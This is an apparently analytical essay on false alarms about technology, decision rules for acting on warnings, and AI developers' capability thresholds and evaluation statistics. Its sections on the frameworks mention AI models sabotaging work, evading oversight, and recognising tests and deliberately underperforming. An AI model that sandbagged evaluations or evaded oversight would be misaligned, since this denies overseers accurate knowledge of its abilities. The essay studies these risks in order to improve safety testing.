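Many people argue, without scoring past forecasts this way, that people have always feared new technology and always been wrong, so they are wrong about AI. In December 2024, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo told a panel on AI that "everything from trains to electricity" had once been considered the end of the world.

A writer on an internet forum looked for serious warnings that trains or electricity would end the world and found none. Victorian doctors did worry that the speed and jolting of trains could drive passengers insane, and some railways made rules about separate carriages for "insane persons". Fears of electricity were partly justified. In 1889 New Yorkers watched a lineman die on overhead wires that were supposed to carry only a low voltage, and many then demanded that companies bury the cables. The forum writer was sympathetic to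 warnings about AI, but Ben Landau-Taylor, who is sceptical of them, agrees about the history. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), he finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse before the First World War.

Other versions of the argument have better evidence, but they concern smaller fears. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady) describes a cycle in which alarm rises, peaks and fades as the public gets used to a product, with printed books, recorded music and films as examples. Newspapers blamed novels for suicides, and in the 1920s they blamed jazz for murder. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) likewise finds recurring worries about novels, radios and smartphones. These examples show that public alarm is a poor guide to danger, but most of the alarms were complaints about morals and taste, and few experts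 had measured any harm.

Landau-Taylor makes a better case by not using trains as an example. The essay argues that since 1918, educated people have repeatedly expected technology to destroy civilisation, first through modern war and then through fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, global warming and now AI. In this account, careful thinkers show each time that a catastrophe is possible in principle. Popular writers then drop the caveats and say it is coming soon, and the public loses interest after 20 or 30 years. Landau-Taylor writes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". The essay still accepts that technology's power to destroy keeps growing, and wants people to judge each warning on its technical merits rather than assume it is false.

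Experts may also be biased toward pessimism. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, a 2023 paper, suggests that people who are too pessimistic about catastrophes may be more likely to study them, and that their work seldom corrects their pessimism. In the forecasts it examines, people who gave high odds to one kind of catastrophe tended to give high odds to others, even apparently unrelated ones. This looks more like temperament than knowledge, although someone who knows how fragile food supplies are could reasonably worry about several kinds of disaster.

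### What the argument leaves out

Lists of this kind mix lay fears with expert forecasts, and the expert forecasts were far from "always wrong". Between 35% and 65% of the plain warnings in the seven cases were false alarms, depending on how treated forecasts are counted. Mazur's figure of 42% falls within that range. None of the forecasts in the long table predicted the end of civilisation, so we can infer little from these rates about warnings on that scale.

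The lists also leave out missed alarms. Pessimists Archive is a collection of old newspaper clippings about feared inventions, and its stated purpose is to counter fear of the new. The investor Marc Andreessen and the computer scientist Andrew Ng have both cited it to argue against fears of AI. Such a collection would leave out asbestos and leaded petrol in the years before people feared them. Landau-Taylor also counts CFCs among the problems that industry solved, but industry replaced them because people believed a warning and governments acted on it.

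People who argue that forecasters underestimate technology also choose their examples selectively. They often cite Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power in 1933, a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. *Failures in technology forecasting* objects that Rutherford's remark prompted Szilard's idea, which makes the failure less surprising than it sounds. A commenter replied that this makes technology look even less predictable. The quotations can also be unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting human-level machines in three to eight years, but Muehlhauser (2016) reports that Minsky denied saying so. Overconfidence was still fairly common. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years.

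A catastrophe that ended civilisation could not appear in the record. Suppose ten technologies had each carried a 10% chance of ending it. Civilisation would survive all ten about 35% of the time, and the survivors would remember ten false alarms, just as they would if none of the technologies had been dangerous. This possibility is not evidence that the dangers were real, and it matters only for warnings that civilisation would end. The worldwide famines that the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s, for example, would have left survivors to record them.

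### Black holes and grey goo

Two fears from around the turn of the century were closer to the AI case because they involved the destruction of the world. One was that particle colliders might create tiny black holes or "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert everything they touched. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, traces the dispute back to 1999 and an American collider, RHIC. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* answered the earlier worry by noting that the Moon has survived billions of years of collisions with cosmic rays.

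In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy have struck the Earth, producing as many collisions as about 100,000 LHC programmes. One good objection was that particles made by cosmic rays move fast and might fly out of the Earth, whereas some of those made in a collider would be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues replied that the Earth would stop electrically charged black holes, and that dense stars would stop even neutral ones, yet those stars still exist.

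The Large Hadron Collider has run since 2009 without harm, though this adds little to the evidence of safety from billions of years of cosmic ray collisions. The alarm was false, but it came mostly from outsiders who disagreed with the experts. In AI, many of the experts are themselves worried. AI Impacts cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5–10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

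Expert reassurance has limits as well. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only as good as the argument behind it:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000 if it is flawed, the total risk is about one in a million, 1,000 times the reported figure. The Shuttle managers' estimate shows that errors of this size happen. Several independent arguments make such an error less likely, and CERN had more than one.

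The other fear was of "grey goo", tiny self-replicating machines that would consume all living things. The engineer K. Eric Drexler coined the phrase in 1986. In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, warned that nanotechnology, robotics and genetic engineering could endanger humanity. Around 2005 some campaigners expected advanced nanomachines within about ten years. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that the scare had distracted people from more serious issues, and argued that useful molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines.

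Grey goo is a much better example for the sceptics than trains are, because technically trained people took it seriously and some proposed strict international controls. The ten-year timetable for the technology was far too optimistic. The warning of harm cannot be scored because nobody has built the machines.

### Have AI researchers cried wolf?

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, moderated the panel that Guo joined in The New York Times' *The A.I. Revolution* (2024). Roose said there was "a crying wolf problem among AI safety advocates", because new systems kept coming out without the world ending.

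The forum writer asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed, and received none that qualified. This is weak evidence, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them were probably sympathetic. Some people sent in proposed precautions that now look too strict, which readers can easily confuse with predictions of disaster. In 2023, for example, The Future Society, a nonprofit, put models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations in a class that might threaten humanity if seriously misaligned, although companies had already released models that large.

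The best-known warnings are hard to prove wrong, which partly explains the lack of failed predictions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, avoids giving dates, according to Palladium. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* examines his older writings and finds a series of dramatic, confident beliefs about technology, with a worse record than its author had expected. Others have given dates. In 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expected AI smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years, a forecast that cannot be proved wrong before 2043. In early 2025 the forum writer accepted that the charge would be fair if AI able to overpower humanity did not arrive within ten years.

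It is too early to call warnings of extinction from AI false alarms. The case for calling warnings of smaller harms false alarms is stronger, since those about GPT-2 and the 2024 elections both overstated the danger.

### The missing dataset

A systematic list of past warnings would reveal more about error rates than further anecdotes would. The forum post *marcel2's quick takes* suggests paying researchers up to $20,000 to compile past claims that a technology would bring catastrophe to society. The list would record whether several people working on the technology thought it dangerous and whether the claim could have withstood scrutiny at the time, which would distinguish Berg's letter from complaints about jazz.

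The proposal covers only warnings, so it would repeat the main fault of the sceptics' lists. A useful dataset would also need to include reassurances, as well as harms that nobody foresaw. Each forecast would need the usual scoring sheet, along with a record of its exact wording and any conditions. Researchers should choose the forecasts by a fixed rule, such as every hazard report from certain institutions in certain years, before looking up what happened. Two people should score each forecast separately, because many of the verdicts require judgement.

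As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a dataset. Pessimists Archive has many more examples than the academic studies but collects only fears, and AI Impacts describes just five cases. The collections by Mazur and by Hansen and Tickner are more systematic, but they also leave out reassurances.

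## How error costs determine when to act on a warning

Between 35% and 65% of the plain warnings in the seven cases were false alarms. Whether that is too many depends on how much harm false alarms and missed alarms each cause. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off whenever they burn toast, because checking the kitchen takes a few seconds and a fire could kill them.

### The trigger point

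The trigger point is the probability of harm above which a precaution is worth taking. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, and *C* the cost of a needless precaution. *L* is the net loss from failing to act on a real hazard, meaning the harm that the precaution would have prevented minus the cost of the precaution. The costs of error are then:

| | Hazard is real | No real hazard |
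|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | 0 | *C* |
| Do nothing | *L* | 0 |

On average, taking the precaution costs (1 − *p*)*C* and doing nothing costs *pL*. The precaution is therefore the better choice when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

If *L* is 50 times *C*, the trigger point is 1 in 51, or about 2%. If the two errors cost the same, the trigger point is 50%.

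*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this reasoning to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who each leave work for an hour lose $60 between them, and a wolf would eat three sheep worth $600 in total. Dividing the cost by the whole loss, as the paper does, gives the same 10% threshold as dividing it by the sum of the cost and the net loss. The boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. If that chance is usually only slightly above 10% when he cries wolf, nearly 90% of his alarms will be false, and the villagers should still come running.

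The example assumes that the villagers save every sheep. If they could save only half, the benefit of coming would halve and the trigger point would double to 20%.

### How strong the evidence must be

Signal detection theory, which deals with decisions based on uncertain evidence, expresses the same rule as a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hazard is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if there is no hazard. With *E* for the evidence and *b* for the base rate, the rule is to act when

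P(*E* if the hazard is real) ÷ P(*E* if there is no hazard) > (*C* ÷ *L*) × (1 − *b*) ÷ *b*

The right-hand side rises when hazards are rare or precautions are expensive, and falls when a missed hazard would be very costly:

| Base rate | Ratio needed if *L* is 5 times *C* | Ratio needed if *L* is 50 times *C* |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 20 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 20 |

A ratio of 20 means that the evidence must be 20 times as likely if the hazard is real as if it is not. When the required ratio is below 1, as in the top right cell, the precaution is worth taking before there is any evidence, and only reassuring evidence can justify dropping it.

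For an alarm that either sounds or stays silent, the likelihood ratio of an alarm is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) derives the rule in this form for weather warnings.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 technologies are hazardous, a base rate of 5%. Experts detect 90% of the hazards and have a false alarm rate of 20%. They raise 45 true alarms and 190 false ones, so only about 19% of their alarms are true. Acting on them can still be much cheaper than ignoring them:

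| Policy | Needless precautions | Missed hazards | Cost if *L* = 50*C* | Cost if *L* = 2*C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every alarm | 190 | 5 | 440*C* | 200*C* |
| Never act | 0 | 50 | 2,500*C* | 100*C* |
| Always act | 950 | 0 | 950*C* | 950*C* |

If *L* is only twice *C*, an alarm from the same experts does not justify a precaution. Following their alarms is best when *L* is between about 4 and 152 times *C*. Above that range, even the 0.7% chance of a hazard when the experts are silent justifies a precaution.

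The historical false alarm ratios would justify precautions at much lower stakes. If 65% of warnings are false, a precaution is worthwhile when *L* is at least about twice *C*. At Mazur's 42%, it is worthwhile even if *L* is somewhat smaller than *C*. But these ratios come from prominent warnings and may not apply to a warning that few experts support.

Alarms for very rare hazards must be much more accurate to justify action. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and *L* at 50 times *C*, the likelihood ratio must be at least about 200. An alarm that detects 90% of such hazards is therefore worth acting on only if its false alarm rate is below 0.5%.

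The trigger formula minimises the average cost, but some people care more about avoiding total costs that would ruin them. Stephenson gives an example in which a hazard such as frost strikes on one day in 30, and protection costs a tenth of the loss. Over a month, a false alarm rate of 8% gives the lowest average loss, and the forecaster catches just under half of the events. For the best protection against an unusually bad month, the forecaster accepts a false alarm rate of 23% and catches about three-quarters.

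### Tornado warnings and the cry wolf effect

This section has so far assumed that a false alarm costs only *C*. False alarms cost more if they also lead people to ignore later warnings, which psychologists call the cry wolf effect. Much of the evidence on this effect comes from tornadoes, because about three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by the economists Simmons and Sutter, compared parts of the United States with different false alarm ratios from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher. An increase in the ratio of one standard deviation, a measure of how much it varied between places, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

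Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and shorter notice had effects of about the same size, so forecasters probably could not have reduced casualties by accepting more of one to get less of the other. Glahn summarises an analysis suggesting that forecasters lowered their threshold for warning during the 1990s, detecting more tornadoes with slightly more false alarms. *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that they later adopted "a higher threshold for warning" without becoming more skilful. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit.

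Casualty figures do not show whether people ignored the warnings. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports on telephone interviews with 804 people soon after warnings or tornadoes in their counties. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. The odds of acting were about 18% lower where the ratio was ten percentage points higher. Yet people did not seem to notice the false alarms. Nearly two-thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, and these ratings did not predict whether they took action. Only 11% of the sample responded, and the researchers urged caution about the result.

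Larger surveys found no such effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States. Neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took shelter or made other preparations. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. On average, residents estimated the ratio at 39%, but it was about 87% in their counties.

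The casualty study measures the outcome that matters most, but areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways its statistical model did not account for. The surveys rely on people's accounts of their own behaviour. Together, this evidence makes a modest cry wolf effect plausible for tornadoes but does not establish its size.

### Experiments on trust in forecasts

A controlled experiment can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had students decide each day whether to salt a town's roads. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), salting cost $1,000 and leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worth the money when the chance of freezing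 was above 20%. Some students received advice from a computer, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salting needlessly.

Students trusted the advice less and made worse decisions when 38 of 56 recommendations were false alarms than when 29 of 45 were. Reducing false alarms slightly below 29 of 45 made no significant difference, and reducing them a lot led to worse decisions. Telling students the probability of freezing helped more than reducing false alarms did.

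*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) describes a game in which players could pay a fixed cost to avoid a possible loss. False alarms did more damage when players received only a recommendation than when they saw a probability. A recommendation implies certainty, so players are more likely to treat a bad outcome as a mistake. Giving players both provided most of the benefits of each.

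Missed alarms also damage trust. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* (2024) describes an online experiment in which people spent less on protection after forecasts with many false alarms. They spent more after forecasts that often missed extreme seasons, whether or not there was a warning, because they no longer believed a forecast of safety.

These studies involve familiar dangers or small sums of money. Lim told Nautilus that tornado warnings may be a poor guide to how people respond to an unprecedented hazard. For example, a faulty siren in Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington State, wrongly signalled a dam failure eight times in four years. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming.

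### Adding lost trust to the formula

If each false alarm also does damage *K* by weakening later warnings, the trigger point becomes (*C* + *K*) ÷ (*C* + *K* + *L*). With *L* at 50 times *C* and *K* at four times *C*, the trigger point rises from 2% to 9%. Damage to trust from missed alarms belongs in *L* and lowers the trigger point.

In their model, Roulston and Smith assume that more people obey warnings when the trigger point is higher. In one case, the cost of acting is 1% of the loss, so the ordinary trigger point is 1%, but only 40% of people would obey warnings issued at that level. Raising the trigger point to about 30%, the best level in this case, increases the share who would obey to 79% and cuts the average cost by more than half.

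Lost trust can therefore justify a much higher trigger point, but this result depends on an assumed relationship between false alarms and obedience, which Roulston and Smith chose for illustration and did not measure. The large saving also requires forecasters to give high probabilities often. When high probabilities are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the trigger point reduces the cost by less than 5%.

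Raising the trigger point also leaves more people without a warning, so it makes sense to try other ways of keeping the public's trust first. PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for people who issue warnings, advises stating the uncertainty in every warning and explaining false alarms afterwards. It reports that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning.

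### Cheap, reversible and staged precautions

A precaution's trigger point falls when its cost falls. Until 2007, US tornado warnings covered whole counties, although a tornado damages only a small part of one. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* calculates that Americans spent 234 million hours a year under warnings, worth $2.7 billion, though many people carried on as normal. Forecasters then began drawing warnings around individual storms, which was expected to cut the warned area by 70% to 75%. If a precaution costs 70% less and prevents as much harm as before, a trigger point of 10% falls to 3%.

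Reversible precautions are less burdensome because people can drop them when the evidence improves. The 1974 pause in gene splicing, for example, was much easier to end than the guidelines that followed. A pause is most useful if researchers can study the danger in the meantime, so it should allow the experiments that would show whether the pause is needed.

A staged response has a separate trigger point for each step. Suppose a hazard would do $1 billion of harm, and a full precaution would prevent all of it for $100 million. The trigger point for the full precaution is then 10%. A $2 million stockpile that would prevent $200 million of the harm has a trigger point of 1%. If the chance of the hazard is 5%, only the stockpile is worth buying. In 1976, US officials could likewise have stockpiled the swine flu vaccine instead of giving it to people immediately.

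### When waiting is worse

Waiting for better evidence can be cheaper than acting, even when the probability is above the trigger point. Suppose the same $1 billion hazard has a 15% chance of being real, acting costs $100 million, and a $5 million study would show within a year whether the hazard is real. If a real hazard would do $200 million of harm during that year, waiting costs an average of $5 million + 0.15 × ($200 million + $100 million), or $50 million, which is less than the cost of acting immediately. But if a real hazard would do $700 million of harm during the year, waiting costs $125 million on average, so acting immediately is cheaper.

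In general, waiting is better when

*S* + *pD* < (1 − *p*)*C*

where *S* is the cost of the study and *D* is the extra harm that a real hazard would do during the delay. The left side is the price of waiting, and the right side is the average saving from avoiding a needless precaution.

This calculation assumes that the study will give a clear answer and that the precaution will still work later. A later ban on CFCs is less effective because those already released go on destroying ozone long afterward. A study of mirror bacteria may not give a clear answer, since a full test would require making them. Waiting is also a poor choice when the precaution takes longer to arrange than the hazard takes to spread, or when only the disaster itself would provide decisive evidence.

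### When nobody can estimate the loss

The most serious objection to the formula is that nobody can estimate *L* for a harm without precedent, and a large enough guess determines the result regardless of the other values. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, and we value each life at $10 million. A $1 billion precaution that would certainly prevent it then has a trigger point of about one in 80 million. No expert can tell a probability of one in 80 million from one a thousand times smaller, so the formula would justify expensive precautions against almost any imaginable catastrophe.

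One reply is to check whether the decision depends on the exact probability. If experts put the chance of a hazard between 1% and 10%, a precaution is worthwhile throughout that range when *L* is more than 99 times *C*, and nowhere in it when *L* is less than 9 times *C*. People can often agree that the ratio of *L* to *C* is above 99 or below 9 without agreeing on an exact figure. This method works well for large but limited harms, such as a regional blackout, but it does not help when both the probability and the loss are wild guesses.

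A second reply is that careless users of the formula set *L* to the whole loss from the catastrophe, when it should include only the loss that the precaution would prevent. If the precaution reduces the chance of extinction by 1% of its original value, *L* should include only 1% of the loss. Precautions can also cause harm, for example by delaying a vaccine that would have stopped a different catastrophe. Counting such effects removes some of the bias towards action, but it adds more unknown numbers to the formula.

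The likelihood ratio can also reflect strong evidence of safety, such as the cosmic ray collisions for particle colliders. But such evidence can leave a small risk. If that risk is one in a million and the loss is a billion times the cost of the precaution, acting is still justified under the formula.

Budgets provide a more practical limit on precautions. A government that spent $1 billion on each of 10,000 remote dangers would need $10 trillion, so it has to choose between them. It can rank precautions by the harm they are expected to prevent per dollar, which requires only relative estimates. But this ranking would still favor precautions against the dangers with the most extreme guesses about expected harm. Some people accept this because they think the stakes are that high. Others would ignore probabilities too small to estimate, even though this means missing some real dangers.

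## Setting capability thresholds for AI models

AI developers cannot estimate the probability of a catastrophe well enough to compare it with a trigger point, so they tie precautions to what a model can do. A capability threshold combines a defined ability, a test for it, and a safeguard that follows if the model has it. For example, a company may decide that once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it will block dangerous biology questions and guard the model's weights more closely. (Anyone who steals the weights, the parameters a model has learned, can run a copy without the safeguards.)

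### The three main frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, but does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. The main thresholds, in paraphrase, are:

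| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Gives novices meaningful help in creating them | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Replaces scarce world-class specialists for a well-funded team | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering itself | None |
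| Cyberattacks | None | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided | Helps with major attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Faster AI research | Doubles the pace of AI progress, or could replace all the company's researchers | Produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Substantially accelerates AI progress, or can replace any research team at similar cost |
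| Loss of control | Could sabotage work in ways that make a later catastrophe much more likely | None | Could evade basic oversight |

Google also has an exploratory threshold for manipulating people's beliefs.

The companies use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. OpenAI compares it with the tools of 2021, Google with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for new weapons, with something like the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline is sensible because each new model adds little compared with the one before, so a company that always compared against last year's model could miss a large increase made of small steps.

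The safeguards are less firmly set than the thresholds. Google recommends a security level for each threshold, using a scale from the research institute Rand that ranks defences by how capable a thief they should stop. But it may accept a lower level if rival models with similar abilities are no better protected. Anthropic used to promise that it would stop training a model if it could not provide the required safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped the promise in February 2026, partly because, as one executive put it, unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

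Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that people had based important decisions on. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change, replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. Both points can be true, and they suggest that a voluntary threshold is a weak guarantee when it becomes hard to keep.

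### Claude Opus 4 and the "zone of ambiguity"

In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, without establishing that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time required these safeguards unless a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, so it added filters for dangerous content and better protection against theft.

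This rule required safeguards unless the developer could show that a model was safe. That is reasonable when the safeguards are inexpensive, and Anthropic later reported that it had implemented its ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost.

OpenAI took the same approach with Astra, a model it was still developing. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level for cyberattacks. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, began monitoring its written reasoning, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security rules. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded from further tests that the model did meet the threshold, so the provisional warning was correct.

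Biological risk has been harder to assess. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" when it rewrote its policy in February. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they end. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but found that its own uncertainty weakened its case.

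Its threshold for AI research has been just as awkward. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the version of the threshold then in force, but said that ruling out a crossing was "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. After that month's rewrite, the company reworded the threshold in April and again in July. The July version counts expected as well as observed progress. That progress must be twice as fast as the company would expect without AI's help, and also twice the fastest sustained rate it had seen without much help from AI. If models would normally improve ninefold in a year, measured by effective computing power, doubling the rate means an 81-fold improvement, or two years' progress in one.

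On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Acting on an expectation gives a company time to prepare, and if the expectation has a date, people can later judge whether it was right. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check than a test result, particularly when the company withholds much of the evidence.

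### What a failed attack proves

Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task *n* times and never succeeds. Its true success rate *p* may still be above zero. The highest rate that is consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the one at which *n* failures in a row would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate |
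|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

(The 3/*n* shortcut is slightly too high for small *n*.)

Attackers may be able to try more often than testers do. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts would probably fail all ten attempts in a test, but someone who ran it 300 times would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

Published evaluations often use few attempts. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of ten attempts at the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and they give its success rate as below 5%. Ten failures alone can only show that the rate is below about 26%. The model's average of 16 steps per attempt is further evidence that a full success was unlikely, but it does not justify a limit of 5%.

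In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use formal statistical tests to assess claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. They apply the method to published data and find that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability were too small to support the accompanying policy claims. They also propose that testers check the evidence after each attempt and stop once it is decisive, which reduces the average number of attempts by up to 40% when the capability is absent.

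Testing a model for many abilities requires a stricter test of each one. If a model is exactly at the danger limit for 20 abilities, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance of at least one false all-clear is 64%. The simplest correction that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive divides the permitted chance of error by the number of tests. Showing that the model's success rate is below 5% would then take 117 failures in a row for each ability instead of 59.

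A flawed test can underestimate a model however many attempts the model gets. Success on the simulated network rises with the amount of computing an agent may use, and nobody has found the point where it levels off, so a model that fails with little computing may succeed with more. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and perform worse than it could. Testers, too, may not try hard enough to bring out a model's abilities. Anthropic has disclosed that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques for this, such as letting the model reason step by step.

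Tests can also come too late. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how well testers track dangerous abilities over time. In its simulations, testing fails when it underestimates the danger or detects a crossed threshold late. Uncertainty about how abilities grow and competition between developers both contribute to these failures. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. An ability that appeared just after an assessment could then have gone unnoticed for up to six months, unless a large increase in computing power prompted an earlier check.

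### Expected harm as a common measure

Companies with different thresholds can respond differently to the same ability. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI rated it High and added safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview completed six of ten, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for it to cross. (Anthropic restricted access to the model anyway.)

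Anterola and colleagues propose comparing such cases by expected harm. For each type of attack, the harm in a year is

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

For ransomware attacks on large companies, the researchers assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI. Half succeed, and each success causes $4 million in harm, for a total of $100 billion. They assume that a model like Mythos Preview, if available to everyone, would add 5,000 attempts a year with a 60% success rate, the rate from the simulated network. The extra harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion. Across ten types of attack, the extra harm totals about $68 billion a year.

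That total depends on who can use the model:

| Who has access | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $136 billion |
| Anyone can use it online | $68 billion |
| Anyone can use it online, with safety filters | $39 billion |
| Only vetted customers | $0.3 billion |
| Only the developer's staff | Under $0.01 billion |

For comparison, the researchers use $1 billion, a figure from California's AI safety law. To get the risk below that figure, safeguards would have to cut it to about 1.5% of its level under open online access.

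The method makes its assumptions visible, but most of the inputs are guesses. The researchers chose figures for each type of attack that would add up to an existing estimate of $500 billion in global cybercrime, and they had no measurements of how well vetting keeps criminals out. They also left out AI's help to defenders. Nearly three-quarters of the $68 billion comes from ordinary crimes such as phishing. By this calculation, even a model that never completed the simulated attack would add about $50 billion, so the $1 billion limit would have ruled out open access to earlier models too. This makes the limit useless for deciding which new model needs extra protection.

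The researchers' proposed trigger is any success on the simulated network with a fixed computing budget, and they don't use the dollar figures to set it. They apply the trigger to the lower end of a confidence interval so that it won't depend on one lucky attempt. But with the interval they use, a single success puts the lower end above zero, so one lucky attempt can still set off the trigger.

The method yields no number for biological weapons because sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to provide estimates of attempts, success rates and losses, as cybercrime does. Any figures would be expert guesses that nobody could check against events. Existing tests don't help much either. Tests of planning knowledge are too easy for current models, and the trials closest to a whole attack are Anthropic's own, which others cannot repeat.

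The researchers divide a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage to get the overall chance. Doubling the chance at any stage doubles the overall chance, but improving a stage that already succeeds 80% of the time can raise it by at most a quarter. Help with planning therefore adds little if attackers could already plan well, which is why the researchers want evidence about the later, practical stages. Alternative routes make those stages easier than they look. With three independent routes that each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one works is 27%.

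A common threshold for AI research is easier to define because it concerns the speed of progress rather than harm. Anterola and colleagues suggest progress at five times the normal rate for three months. This gives the same extra progress as doubling the rate for a year, which brings the OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds close together. They calculate that Anthropic's progress up to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times the earlier rate. That is well short of five but above the doubling in Anthropic's policy, although the policy's threshold also depends on the cause of the speedup and uses a stricter baseline.

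### Applying the historical record

Past forecasts suggest several changes to these frameworks, though some cases point the other way.

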